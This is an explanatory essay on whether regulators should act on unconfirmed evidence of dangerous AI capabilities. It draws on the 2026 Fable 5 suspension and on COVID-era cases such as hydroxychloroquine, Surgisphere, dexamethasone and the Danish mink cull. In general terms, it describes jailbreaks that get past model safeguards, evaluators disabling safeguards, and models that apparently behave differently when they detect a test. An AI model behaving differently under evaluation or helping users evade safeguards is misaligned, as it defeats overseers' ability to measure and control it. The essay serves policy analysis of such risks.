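# Acting on early evidence of dangerous AI capabilities before it is confirmed

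## What is immature evidence, and why might a regulator act on it?

Immature evidence is a finding that nobody has yet repeated, checked independently or tested with a stronger study design. AI regulators often encounter it. In the first weeks after a company releases a new model, most of what is known about its dangers comes from the company or the first outside team to test it, and checking those findings properly can take longer than regulators can comfortably delay a decision. Public health officials have long had to decide whether to act on such findings and what kind of measure to use, but the problem is fairly new in AI policy.

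Suppose that three days after a company releases a model, a regulator learns that one research team got it to find security flaws in software and write code that exploits one of them. A second team would need weeks to check the claim, and a study of whether ordinary people could do real damage with the model would take months. If the regulator restricts the model now, the report may turn out to be mistaken or trivial, but if it waits, someone could use the model to attack a hospital before the report is confirmed.

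The US government faced nearly this choice in June 2026. Anthropic, an American AI developer, released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's protections and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The government learned of their report and, on June 12, issued a letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a closely related model. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

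### What counts as confirmation

Confirmation means support for a finding from an independent team, a stronger study design, or both. Peer review, which people often mistake for confirmation, is a check by a few other researchers on whether a paper's methods and reasoning look sound before a journal publishes it. These reviewers seldom rerun the experiment, so a paper can pass peer review and still be immature evidence. A preprint (a paper made public before peer review) can be well confirmed if two other laboratories have already got the same result.

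Replication means running the same test again, and it is most useful when a different team does it. It catches flukes, coding errors and results that depended on peculiarities of the first team's setup. It does not help when the test measures the wrong thing. For example, researchers score AI models with standard question sets called benchmarks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that many benchmarks have multiple-choice formats in which a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Ten teams could rerun such a benchmark and all get the same inflated score. The remedy is a stronger study design, such as one that uses open-ended questions or a realistic task.

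When the original team repeats a test, the result becomes less subject to chance, but mistakes in the setup can remain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, generally runs each task ten times on each model. The same people produce all ten results with the same equipment, so any mistake in the setup affects all of them.

### Evaluations and uplift

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as a major cyberattack. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Some evaluations are question sets that a computer grades, and others are long written tasks, such as drafting the instructions for a laboratory experiment. Others place the model in a "cyber range", a network of computers that imitates a target. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in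 UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in one of the institute's ranges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step break-in at a company in 2 of 10 attempts. Two successes are enough to establish that the model could do it under those conditions, but the conditions were favorable because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Failures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, another model that the UK AI Security Institute tested, could not complete a range built around industrial control systems. The institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing sections of the range. Results also depend on the testers' effort. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two weeks spent improving the tools and instructions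 around a leading model, which raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model. And some models can now tell a test from real use, so they may behave differently in the two. A regulator who holds off because of a reassuring first evaluation is therefore relying on immature evidence, just as one who acts on an alarming first evaluation is.

An evaluation of the model alone leaves out the person using it. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already have. To measure it, researchers give one group the model and another group only the usual tools, most often an internet connection, and compare the results. The UK AI Security Institute did this with people who had no scientific background and asked them to write a protocol, a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus.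 Those with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. (Odds are not probabilities. If 10 in 100 people had succeeded with the internet alone, an odds ratio of 4.7 would put the figure with AI at about 34 in 100, not 47.)

That is a large effect, and the whole interval lies well above 1, the value for no uplift. But writing a feasible protocol is still some way from producing a virus. A stronger study would have participants do the lab work, again with a comparison group, and it could find a smaller effect or none. Uplift results are also hard to compare across teams, because the field had no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do when *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025.

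Whether a finding matters can depend on the baseline. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it. If these results are right, the researchers' observation was true, but Fable 5 gave almost no uplift over other models. Anthropic was testing its own product while a government order kept it off the market, so a regulator would want an outsider to repeat the tests.

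### A capability and access to it

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model's users from reaching its dangerous capabilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block suspicious ones. A jailbreak gets past safeguards, typically by wording a request so that the model or classifier fails to recognise it as harmful. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, such as most of the help a model could give with attacking computer networks.

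"This model can do something dangerous" may mean that the model has the capability, or that the people who use it can access that capability. Fable 5 is an unusually clear example of the difference because Anthropic released the same underlying model twice. It released the model as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and as Fable 5, with much heavier safeguards, to the public. The underlying model has the same capabilities under both names, but what a member of the public can make it do depends on how well the safeguards work.

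The two claims call for different tests. To find the most a model can do, testers disable safeguards that would get in the way. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that the UK AI Security Institute disabled some cybersecurity safeguards in its evaluations for this reason. The resulting score describes a version of the model that the public may never be offered. To find what users can reach, testers leave the safeguards on, try to break them, and measure how much skill and time that takes. By late 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. An expert broke one system in 10 minutes with a publicly known trick. Breaking another, released six months later, took experts more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both systems count as "jailbroken", but a casual user would find the second much harder to break.

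A regulator can infer little from a model's capability about how easily users can get past its safeguards. When the institute compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack, ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (an R² of 0.097). The strength of safeguards seems to depend on how much effort the developer puts into them. A regulator can also infer little about danger from a report of a jailbreak until somebody establishes what the jailbreak gave access to. The Amazon researchers had shown that a user could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the argument afterwards was over whether they had reached anything that mattered.

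Evidence that an open-weight model has a capability is close to being evidence that the public has it too. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Users can then cheaply remove the model's refusals and switch off any classifier.

### Two errors, and how far each can be undone

A regulator who acts on immature evidence risks premature action, which means imposing a restriction because of a finding that turns out to be wrong or unimportant. Even a finding that holds up in every replication may not be important enough to justify the restriction. A regulator who waits for confirmation risks harmful delay, in which people suffer harm that earlier action would have prevented. No policy eliminates both risks. Demanding more evidence before acting makes premature action rarer but harmful delay more common.

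Timely action that prevents an attack may later look just like an overreaction, because no attack happens. The effects of premature action are easier to see, since they include complaints, lost revenue and a named official who signed the order. This probably biases the record against early action, which is a reason to be cautious about judging a decision only by how it turned out.

How bad each error is depends heavily on reversibility. A measure is reversible if a government can lift it later with little lasting harm, which is usually true of a two-week hold on a release but not of breaking up a company. The June 2026 order was legally reversible, and the government lifted it within three weeks, but customers around the world lost a working tool in the meantime. The new classifier that Anthropic added to block the reported technique also outlasted the order, and by Anthropic's own account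 it flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and imposing a rule after a successful attack on a power grid does not undo the attack. If a mistaken restriction can be lifted next month but a mistaken release is permanent, a fairly modest probability of danger may be enough to justify acting. The action threshold is the probability above which acting now is better than waiting, and it depends on how much harm would come from restricting a safe model or failing to restrict a dangerous one.

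### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Acting too early "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", and waiting for conclusive data "can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". They describe the dilemma without trying to resolve it, and they make no policy recommendations. A mistaken rule does most of its damage by staying in force, so a measure that expires unless renewed carries less risk of entrenchment than a permanent one.

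They trace it to two causes. The first is that researchers often cannot explain why a model produces a given output, and tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in use. The second is that developers hold much of the evidence. A company knows what data it trained a model on, what problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests, and it may be running a stronger system in-house that no outsider has seen. An outside team with access to a finished model can repeat a test fairly cheaply, but repeating a leading model's training to find out where an ability came from would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

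The speed of AI progress makes both problems worse. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Even a six-month study may confirm a finding about a model that its developer has already replaced.

Companies face the dilemma too. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. None of them had shown that the models would, but they judged the uncertainty reason enough to add safeguards they could later relax.

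People who accept this description still disagree about whether it is worse to act too early or too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes an earlier and starker warning against waiting, that a sudden leap in capabilities could "even make mitigation impossible". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes the opposing camp as wanting compelling evidence before governments adopt any "highly committal" policy. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a short, reversible restriction is not very committal.

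The COVID-19 pandemic provides many more finished cases for testing these ideas than AI policy does. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recounts that the preparations did not anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Governments and doctors then had to decide about drugs, masks and schools within weeks, often based on small studies and preprints. Larger and better studies followed, some within months, and upheld some of the early findings while overturning others. The comparison with AI is limited because a virus has no developer that holds the evidence about it or can patch it overnight, but we can still check early findings, and the decisions based on them, against what later turned out to be true.

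## How well did early COVID treatment studies hold up?

Early COVID treatment studies had a mixed record, and a study's design predicted its reliability much better than whether it was published in a journal. Randomised trials assign patients to a drug by chance, while observational studies compare patients whose doctors chose to give the drug with patients whose doctors did not. Most early claims that a drug saved lives came from observational studies, and most of those claims did not hold up in larger trials.

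### From preprint to journal

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 life sciences preprints, 87 of them about COVID, with the versions that journals had published by the end of April 2020. A main conclusion changed in 17.2% of the COVID abstracts and 7.2% of the others, but only one of the 184 published papers contradicted its own preprint. The sample probably makes preprints look more reliable than they were, because journals had published only 4% of COVID preprints by then, and the worst ones were presumably less likely to be among them.

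Randomised trials changed even less between preprint and journal article. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) examined 109 trials of COVID drugs. In 81 of them, every outcome matched between the two versions. Nine trials had small changes in the size of an effect and one had an effect that switched direction, but no result gained or lost statistical significance and no overall conclusion changed. The median gap between preprint and article was 121 days, so a health ministry that waited for the journal version would typically have delayed its decision by about four months and learned almost nothing new.

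The results are less clear when observational studies are included. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) compared different versions of 139 studies of all designs and found that the abstract's conclusion had changed in 33 of them (24%). However, its definition of a change was broad and included adding or deleting a note of uncertainty.

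All of these comparisons test whether a paper agrees with its earlier draft. This is a weak test, because a fabricated study can go from preprint to journal unchanged.

In *Natural Language Processing to Assess the Role of Preprints in COVID-19 Policy*, Evans, Angelli-Nichols and colleagues traced 600 preprints that two US government bodies cited in their COVID guidance. Journals published 486 of them during the study period. In 105 cases the published version differed in a way that could have altered the guidance, and in 44 of those the change did bear on the actual advice. In most of the others, the advice was too general for the change to matter, or it drew on several sources and leaned toward caution. The agencies updated their guidance for only nine of the papers with policy-relevant changes. Failing to recheck preprints after publication seems to have been a bigger problem than citing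 them in the first place.

### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for autoimmune diseases such as lupus. In March 2020, *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* (Gautret et al., 2020) reported on 36 French patients, 20 of whom had taken hydroxychloroquine. After six days, 70% of the treated patients tested negative for the virus, compared with 12.5% of the 16 untreated patients. All six patients who had also taken azithromycin, an antibiotic, tested negative.

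The researchers did not assign these patients to treatment at random. The untreated group consisted of patients at another center and patients who had refused the drug, and the average ages of the two groups differed by about 14 years. The researchers also left six of the original 26 treated patients out of the analysis. According to *Hydroxychloroquine and Coronavirus Disease 2019*, a systematic review, three of the six had gone into intensive care, one had died, one had suffered side effects and one had recovered early. Counting all six as failures would cut the success rate from 70% to 54%. In the untreated group, five of the 16 patients had no test result for day six, which exaggerated the number still infected. Other researchers re-analysed the data without the missing tests and found no difference between the groups on any day from the third to the sixth. The study's outcome was also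 a swab result, so even a real effect on it would not have shown that the drug kept anyone alive.

There was little other evidence on hydroxychloroquine. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* recounts that the first clinical results for chloroquine, a close relative, came from a Chinese government news briefing in February, and that outsiders could not analyse them properly. On March 28 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless issued an emergency use authorisation for both drugs, covering hospital patients who could not join a trial.

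An emergency use authorisation lets doctors use an unapproved product, or an approved product for a new purpose, during a declared emergency. Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence that a drug works, normally from controlled trials. For an emergency authorisation, the FDA needs only to reasonably believe that the product may work and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The agency can revoke the authorisation when that belief is no longer reasonable.

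The early evidence for hydroxychloroquine stopped holding up on June 5, 2020, when the British trial RECOVERY announced its result. Among 4,716 hospital patients, those given the drug had 1.09 times the risk of death of those who were not, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.23 (Ioannidis, 2022, *High-cited favorable studies for COVID-19 treatments ineffective in large trials*). That interval is consistent with a very small benefit or a moderate harm, but not with the cure that politicians had been promoting. The FDA revoked its authorisation of the drug on June 15, eleven weeks after issuing it.

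As a legal instrument, the authorisation worked as intended. The FDA granted it on weak evidence and revoked it ten days after strong evidence arrived. But Watson (2022) reports in *Rise of the preprint* that doctors were still prescribing the drug above normal levels nine months after the French paper. The rush also caused shortages for people who needed the drug for other conditions. Researchers kept citing the early studies too. Ioannidis checked 60 recent citations of the most-cited papers that had made failed COVID treatments look promising, and only nine were critical.

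The journal retracted the French paper in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024), more than four years too late to guide treatment. It said that it could not confirm whether recruitment had begun only after ethical approval, and that patients should have given informed consent to take azithromycin. Three of the paper's authors had also told the journal that they were concerned about how the results were presented and interpreted. One of them believed that the laboratories in Marseille and Nice had tested or interpreted swabs differently, which would have biased the comparison. Five other authors, including Gautret, disputed the retraction.

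### Surgisphere

On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet* published what looked like a far better study of the same drug. It covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, according to *Antimalarial and cytotoxic drugs on COVID-19 and the cardiovascular burden*, and linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to more deaths and heart problems. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it had pooled hospitals' electronic records.

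Three days later the World Health Organization paused testing of hydroxychloroquine in Solidarity, its international drug trial. *Antiparasitic Drugs against SARS-CoV-2* notes that many other trials stopped too. RECOVERY kept recruiting because its independent monitoring committee looked at the deaths in the trial so far and saw no reason to stop.

*Repurposing Chloroquine Against Multiple Diseases With Special Attention to SARS-CoV-2* describes how outside researchers soon noticed that the reported doses were higher than those the FDA had set and that the death counts did not match official statistics. Independent reviewers asked for the raw data and did not get it. Three of the four authors then retracted the paper, two weeks after it was published. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on the company's data. Watson reports that investigators found that the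 datasets were fake.

Pausing the trials was premature, but it did fairly little harm, since the World Health Organization restarted its arm on June 3, after nine days. However, pausing recruitment also stops the collection of the evidence that would show whether the pause was justified.

The paper did not name the hospitals, so readers could not check the data with them. But there was already reason to distrust the database weeks before *The Lancet* published the paper. In April, a preprint based on the same company's database had suggested that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, improved survival. The preprint included more African patients than there were recorded COVID cases in all of Africa at the time.

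RECOVERY later found, as the *Lancet* paper had, that hydroxychloroquine had no benefit. The match doesn't make the paper reliable, because a conclusion based on made-up data can be correct by luck.

### Dexamethasone

The RECOVERY trial, which Peter Horby and Martin Landray led from the University of Oxford, is the main reason anyone knew by the summer of 2020 which COVID drugs worked. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* describes it as a "pragmatic, multi-arm, adaptive randomized trial".

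"Pragmatic" meant that the trial enrolled ordinary patients in ordinary hospitals and added little work for staff. A doctor entered a patient's details on a website, and a computer randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or with one of several drugs. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later, which is easy to record and hard to dispute. "Multi-arm" meant that several drugs shared one comparison group, so the trial needed fewer patients than separate trials of each drug would have. "Adaptive" meant that the organisers could drop or add drugs without starting again. The independent committee monitored the results as they accumulated, but the investigators did not see them, which kept the investigators from stopping the trial when chance made a drug look effective.

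One of the drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap and common steroid. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 482 of the 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone died (22.9%), compared with 1,110 of the 4,321 on usual care (25.7%). That is about one death prevented for every 36 patients treated. The drug cut deaths by up to a third among patients on ventilators but did not benefit patients who needed no oxygen. These effects are important, but a small study would almost certainly have missed them. A drug with dexamethasone's average effect would have prevented about half a death among the 20 treated patients in the French hydroxychloroquine paper.

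Horby saw the result late on a Friday. "We had to try and break it," he told Watson, and the trial's statisticians spent the weekend rechecking the analysis and looking for imbalances in the data. The team announced the result in a press release around midday on Tuesday, June 16. The National Health Service endorsed the drug, and hospitals across the UK were using it by late afternoon. The preprint came out six days after the announcement, and the journal article about a month after it.

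Britain adopted dexamethasone before any independent team had repeated the finding, so the evidence was, strictly speaking, immature. The decision was still easy to defend. The trial was much stronger than the earlier observational studies of steroids, it measured deaths, and its patients came from the health service's own hospitals. Pharmacies already stocked dexamethasone, and doctors knew its side effects from decades of use. They could also have stopped prescribing it right away if the result had proved wrong.

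RECOVERY's finding that dexamethasone reduced deaths held up. Kim and colleagues pooled 11 smaller steroid trials and got a mortality ratio of 0.91, close to RECOVERY's 0.89, though the smaller trials had too few patients to show a benefit on their own (their interval ran from 0.80 to 1.04). Watson cites an estimate that dexamethasone had saved a million lives worldwide by the end of 2020. Nobody could have counted those lives directly, so the number is best taken as a rough order of magnitude.

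### What the reliable findings had in common

Randomisation seems to have mattered most. *Concordance between the results of randomized and non-randomized interventional clinical trials* (Shepshelovich, Yahav and colleagues, 2021) covers 104 comparisons from non-randomised studies of COVID drugs. In 32 of them, patients who got the drug were significantly more likely to survive. Large randomised trials failed to reproduce 28 of those 32 results. An official who took these figures at face value would expect a survival benefit reported by a non-randomised study to be wrong seven times out of eight.

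That is probably a little harsh. The studies date from before November 2020, and many were about drugs that block interleukin-6, a molecule involved in inflammation. A large trial later found that one of these drugs, tocilizumab, reduces deaths, so some of the 28 may have been right.

For well-understood reasons, observational studies can make a drug look too good. Doctors may save a scarce drug for the patients with the best chances. A subtler problem is immortal time bias. If doctors usually give a drug on the third day in hospital, a patient who dies on the first day counts as untreated, while everyone in the treated group has survived long enough to get the drug. The drug then appears to save lives even if it does nothing. Only eight of the 104 comparisons adjusted for this bias. Assigning patients by chance at the outset, and counting everyone in the group they were assigned to, removes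 both problems. Randomised trials of AI assistance rely on the same logic.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Agreement of treatment effects from observational studies and randomized controlled trials* (2022) paired observational and randomized evidence on three COVID drugs and found agreement in 21 of 27 pairs. But a pair also counted as agreeing when neither side found a significant effect, and most pairs combined several observational studies. So observational evidence can be decent when several studies are combined, but an official in March 2020 did not have that many and had to decide what to make of the first exciting result.

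Trial size was the next most important factor, even among randomised trials. Kim and colleagues compared 175 small trials of COVID treatments with 46 large ones. For each treatment, they divided the small trials' odds ratio by the large trials' odds ratio, so a figure below 1 meant that the small trials were more favourable to the treatment. The pooled figure was 0.85, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.95. For small trials that came out no later than the year of the first large one, it was 0.81. For example, 29 small trials of convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood, together suggested that it cut deaths by about a fifth, but nine large ones found essentially no effect. This is partly because small trials with unremarkable results often go unpublished, while those with results that are favourable by chance get attention.

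A study can be reported as large and randomised without being either, and open data can help others discover this. In November 2020 Egyptian researchers posted a preprint on what was then the largest randomised trial of ivermectin, reporting 90% fewer deaths. This result was enough to swing several influential reviews in the drug's favor. Watson describes how Kyle Sheldrick, an Australian doctor, and four colleagues eventually found impossible numbers and duplicated records in the data, and the preprint server withdrew the paper in July 2021. RECOVERY did not post its patients' records online either, so full public access was evidently not essential to a trial's credibility. Staff at known hospitals had enrolled RECOVERY's patients, and an independent committee had seen the results.

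The value of a protocol fixed in advance is harder to isolate, because well-run trials tend to have all of these features at once. But it guards against a real danger, that researchers will change their outcome or analysis after seeing the results. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, followed 119 trials from preprint to journal and found that eight had changed their primary outcome. One trial reported no benefit in its preprint but a benefit in the journal, after its investigators changed the statistical method. RECOVERY's investigators had committed to counting deaths at 28 days, which left them much less room to search for a more favorable result.

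### Whether peer review helped

In these three cases, peer review was a misleading guide to which findings to trust. The two papers that misled people had passed it, while the finding that saved lives came out in a press release. The French hydroxychloroquine paper was submitted on March 16 and accepted on March 17, according to *COVID-19 Research*. Surgisphere's data passed review at two of the world's most prestigious medical journals.

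Three famous cases prove little on their own, since they are famous partly because they are surprising. But the wider evidence also weakens the case for waiting for peer review. Bai and colleagues followed 119 trials from preprint to journal article, and only two changed their main conclusion. One was the switch to a positive result just described. In the other, the authors had withdrawn the preprint because of statistical errors, and the corrected article reported no benefit.

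Publication in a journal is some evidence that a trial is sound. Preprints at low risk of bias were published at about three times the rate of those at high risk, and trials with more than 1,000 participants at about twice the rate of those with 200 or fewer. But the preprint already gives the size of the trial, and a competent statistician can assess much of its design in an afternoon, whereas the median wait for journal publication was 186 days.

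Most of the people who caught the worst errors were outsiders who obtained the data, or compared it with public records, after publication. Officials can reasonably tolerate more false positives in an epidemic, but they can still ask on the first day who has seen the raw data.

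## What happened when governments acted on early COVID warnings?

Most early claims about COVID drugs were wrong, but the early findings behind five well-known government decisions all held up in some form. Some of those decisions still went badly, either because the effect was real but smaller than feared or because officials chose a measure that was too broad or too hard to undo.

### Denmark's mink

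Mink catch the coronavirus easily, and Denmark had about 17 million farmed mink when the virus first reached one of its mink farms in June 2020. By November 2 it had reached 191 farms, and mink were passing mutated versions back to people. The Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's national laboratory for infectious diseases, was most worried about a variant called Cluster 5, which had four changes in the spike protein, the part of the virus that the leading vaccines targeted.

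On November 2, *Assessing cross-neutralization activity for SARS-CoV-2 spike mutants* (Fomsgaard and Lassauniere, 2020) described a test of blood serum from nine people who had recovered from an earlier strain. In eight samples, antibodies blocked Cluster 5 less well than they blocked the ordinary virus, in one case by 93%. The ninth sample was above the test's upper limit against both viruses, so it could not have shown a drop. The two scientists called the result preliminary and said a repeat experiment was under way.

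The institute had stronger evidence that mink were driving the local epidemic. Its risk assessment, dated a day later and filed with Fomsgaard and Lassauniere's note, reported that mink strains made up 53% of sequenced human cases in North Jutland in early October, up from 18% in September. The institute concluded that continuing to farm mink into 2021 would pose a significant risk to public health. The ministry had asked only how large the risk was, so the institute did not compare a cull with milder measures.

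Ministers decided that same evening to have every mink in the country killed, with a bonus for farmers who did it quickly, according to the legal assessment *Retlig vurdering af spørgsmålet om statsminister Mette Frederiksens ansvar i Minksagen* (Jensen, Rytter and Vestergaard, 2022). Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced the order the next afternoon.

Five days after the announcement, the Danish Medicines Agency (Lægemiddelstyrelsen) reviewed the same nine samples and was much less alarmed. Antibody strength had fallen 2.6-fold on average. The agency's *Implications of mutations in the spike protein of Danish mink-derived SARS-CoV-2 isolates* (2020) explains that this kind of test varies so much that such a difference has "at best, low biological significance". The agency thought Cluster 5 was very unlikely to make vaccines fail across the population, though it could not rule out failures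 in people who responded weakly to a vaccine. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *Detection of new SARS-CoV-2 variants related to mink* (2020) still called for further investigation.

The repeat experiment found the same effect. Lassaunière, Fonager and colleagues (2021), in *In vitro Characterization of Fitness and Convalescent Antibody Neutralization of SARS-CoV-2*, retested eight of the original samples with fresh materials and then expanded the panel to 44. The median antibody titre (roughly, how far a sample can be diluted and still block the virus) was 62 against the ordinary virus and 39.5 against Cluster 5. Only one of the 44 samples showed a drop of more than fourfold, the threshold for resistance. So the early result was correct, but the effect was too small to support the fear that Cluster 5 would defeat the vaccines. The variant may also have been dying out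 already. *Preliminary report of an outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 in mink and mink farmers* reports that it was found in 12 people and on five farms, all in August and September, and was no longer circulating among people by February 2021.

The government had no legal authority for the order, and Parliament did not pass the necessary law until more than a month after the cull began (The Independent). A commission later found that Frederiksen had "grossly" misled the country, though she may not have known that the order was unlawful (Euronews, 2022). She still defends the order as the right decision at the time (Courthouse News). Haste made the legal problem easier to miss, but a government lawyer could have identified it that evening without knowing anything about antibodies. The failure therefore had little to do with the evidence being preliminary.

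In 2021 the Danish government expected the mink affair to cost between 15.6 and 18.8 billion kroner. By early 2026 the estimate was 29.1 billion, or nearly 4 billion euros, and the last compensation cases were due to finish in late 2028, according to B.T.'s *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026). A slightly earlier breakdown by the food and agriculture ministry (Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri, 2025) assigns 17.3 billion to compensation for closing businesses and 4.3 billion to demolishing the farms. Some of the money was probably overpayment. The Local's *Danish mink fur breeders received too much compensation* (2024) describes an analysis suggesting that inflated skin valuations could have made the scheme 50% more expensive than necessary. Ipsen's *Kun 43 procent af minkvirksomhederne har fået endelig nedlukningserstatning* (2026) reported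 that nearly 700 businesses were still waiting for a final settlement in October 2026.

Denmark's mink industry never recovered, with 1,147 farms in 2020 and seven in October 2026. Those seven must close by August 2029 because the government will not seek an exemption from a coming EU ban, according to Ipsen's *Minkavl i Danmark forbydes* (2026).

What ministers knew that evening justified strong action against infected farms, and the spread to people would have justified it even if nobody had tested Cluster 5. The case for killing every healthy herd at once was much weaker. Farmers were about to kill most of the animals for their fur anyway, and the institute expected only about 20% to remain as breeding stock. The government could have let healthy farms finish the season and decided about the breeding animals a few weeks later. Waiting would have exposed some farm workers to more risk while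 the virus was still spreading between farms, but it would have left time for the Medicines Agency's review and the repeat experiment.

### The Alpha variant

A month later, British officials were looking at a variant, later named Alpha, that shared a spike change with the Danish mink virus. The UK government's *New variant SRS-CoV-2* (2020), a draft paper for ministers dated December 13, warned that such changes might help the virus spread. On December 17, the government's main scientific advisory group still did not know how much faster the variant was spreading, according to *SAGE 73 minutes* (2021).

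The answer came the next day from NERVTAG (2020), a government advisory group on respiratory viruses. Its chair was Peter Horby, who also co-led the RECOVERY drug trial. The group had four kinds of evidence:

- Genetic sequences suggested that Alpha's growth rate was 71% higher than that of other variants, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 75%.
- The reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, was higher in places with more Alpha, by between 0.39 and 0.93.
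- Swabs from Alpha patients tested positive after fewer rounds of amplification, which suggested that they contained more virus.
- A separate estimate from the sequencing data also pointed to more virus in Alpha samples.

The increase in R mattered most for policy. If restrictions held the older variants to an R of 0.9, their outbreak would shrink. Under the same restrictions, Alpha's R would be higher by 0.39 to 0.93, or about 1.3 to 1.8 in total, and Alpha would grow quickly. It had already grown exponentially during England's November lockdown.

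Each kind of evidence had weaknesses. Swab results, for example, depend partly on how long people have been ill when they are tested, and a variant can become common by luck. The committee thought luck was unlikely to explain Alpha's spread, because Alpha had outgrown many competitors at a time when infections were already common. It had only "moderate confidence" that Alpha was substantially more transmissible. It also listed what it could not yet judge, including whether Alpha was deadlier (four deaths in about 1,000 cases) and whether it evaded immunity. Better data on both were at least a week away.

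On December 19, the government cancelled most of the planned relaxation of rules for Christmas, and a third national lockdown followed on January 6. *Coronavirus*, a House of Commons report on the pandemic, quotes NERVTAG's favourable view of how quickly ministers responded to its warning. The wave was still worse than the first, with 1,820 deaths reported on January 20 alone. The next section, on the costs of waiting, discusses whether the lockdown should have come sooner.

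Later studies supported the warning. Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, put Alpha's reproduction number 43% to 90% above that of earlier variants. Other work found that Alpha was also deadlier. The fear that Alpha would evade immunity was mostly unfounded. Lassaunière and colleagues list it as the exception among the major early variants because antibodies from earlier infections still worked well against it.

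The decision was a good one on the evidence available on December 18, even though that evidence was only a day old and nobody outside Britain had checked it. The methods relied on different measurements and supported the same conclusion, and a week's delay would have run through Christmas, when millions of households planned to mix. Ministers could lift the restrictions at any time, but that would not restore the Christmas people had missed or the income closed businesses had lost.

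### The gap between vaccine doses

Alpha also made vaccination more urgent while vaccines were scarce. On December 30, 2020, Britain decided to give as many people as possible a first dose and to delay the second for up to 12 weeks. Pfizer's main trial had spaced its doses three weeks apart, and the company warned that it had no data showing that one dose protected people for longer.

The advisers' argument was mainly arithmetic. They estimated from the trial data that one Pfizer dose was about 89% effective in the third week after the injection, compared with 95% for two doses. At those rates, 1,000 doses would protect about an additional 890 people if used as first doses and about 60 if used as second doses. When supply is fixed, giving more people a first dose protects more people as long as one dose is more than half as effective as two. The policy would therefore keep its advantage unless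 the effectiveness of one Pfizer dose fell to about 48%.

That margin made the decision easier to defend than the lack of direct evidence suggests. The 89% estimate was uncertain, with an interval from 52% to 97%, but even the low end was above 48%. Nobody knew whether protection would fade sharply between week three and week 12, though experience with other vaccines suggested it would not. Some scientists also worried that a large, partly protected population would encourage resistant variants.

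Evidence from AstraZeneca's trials soon supported the longer gap. Voysey, Costa Clemens and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in February 2021 that two doses were 81% effective with a gap of at least 12 weeks and 55% effective with a gap under six weeks. The trials had not assigned the gaps at random, so differences between the people on each schedule may explain some of the result. *Extended interval BNT162b2 vaccination enhances peak antibody generation* (Parry, Bruton and colleagues, 2022) found that among people over 80 given the Pfizer vaccine, peak antibody levels were 3.5 times as high in those who had waited 12 weeks between doses as in those who had waited three.

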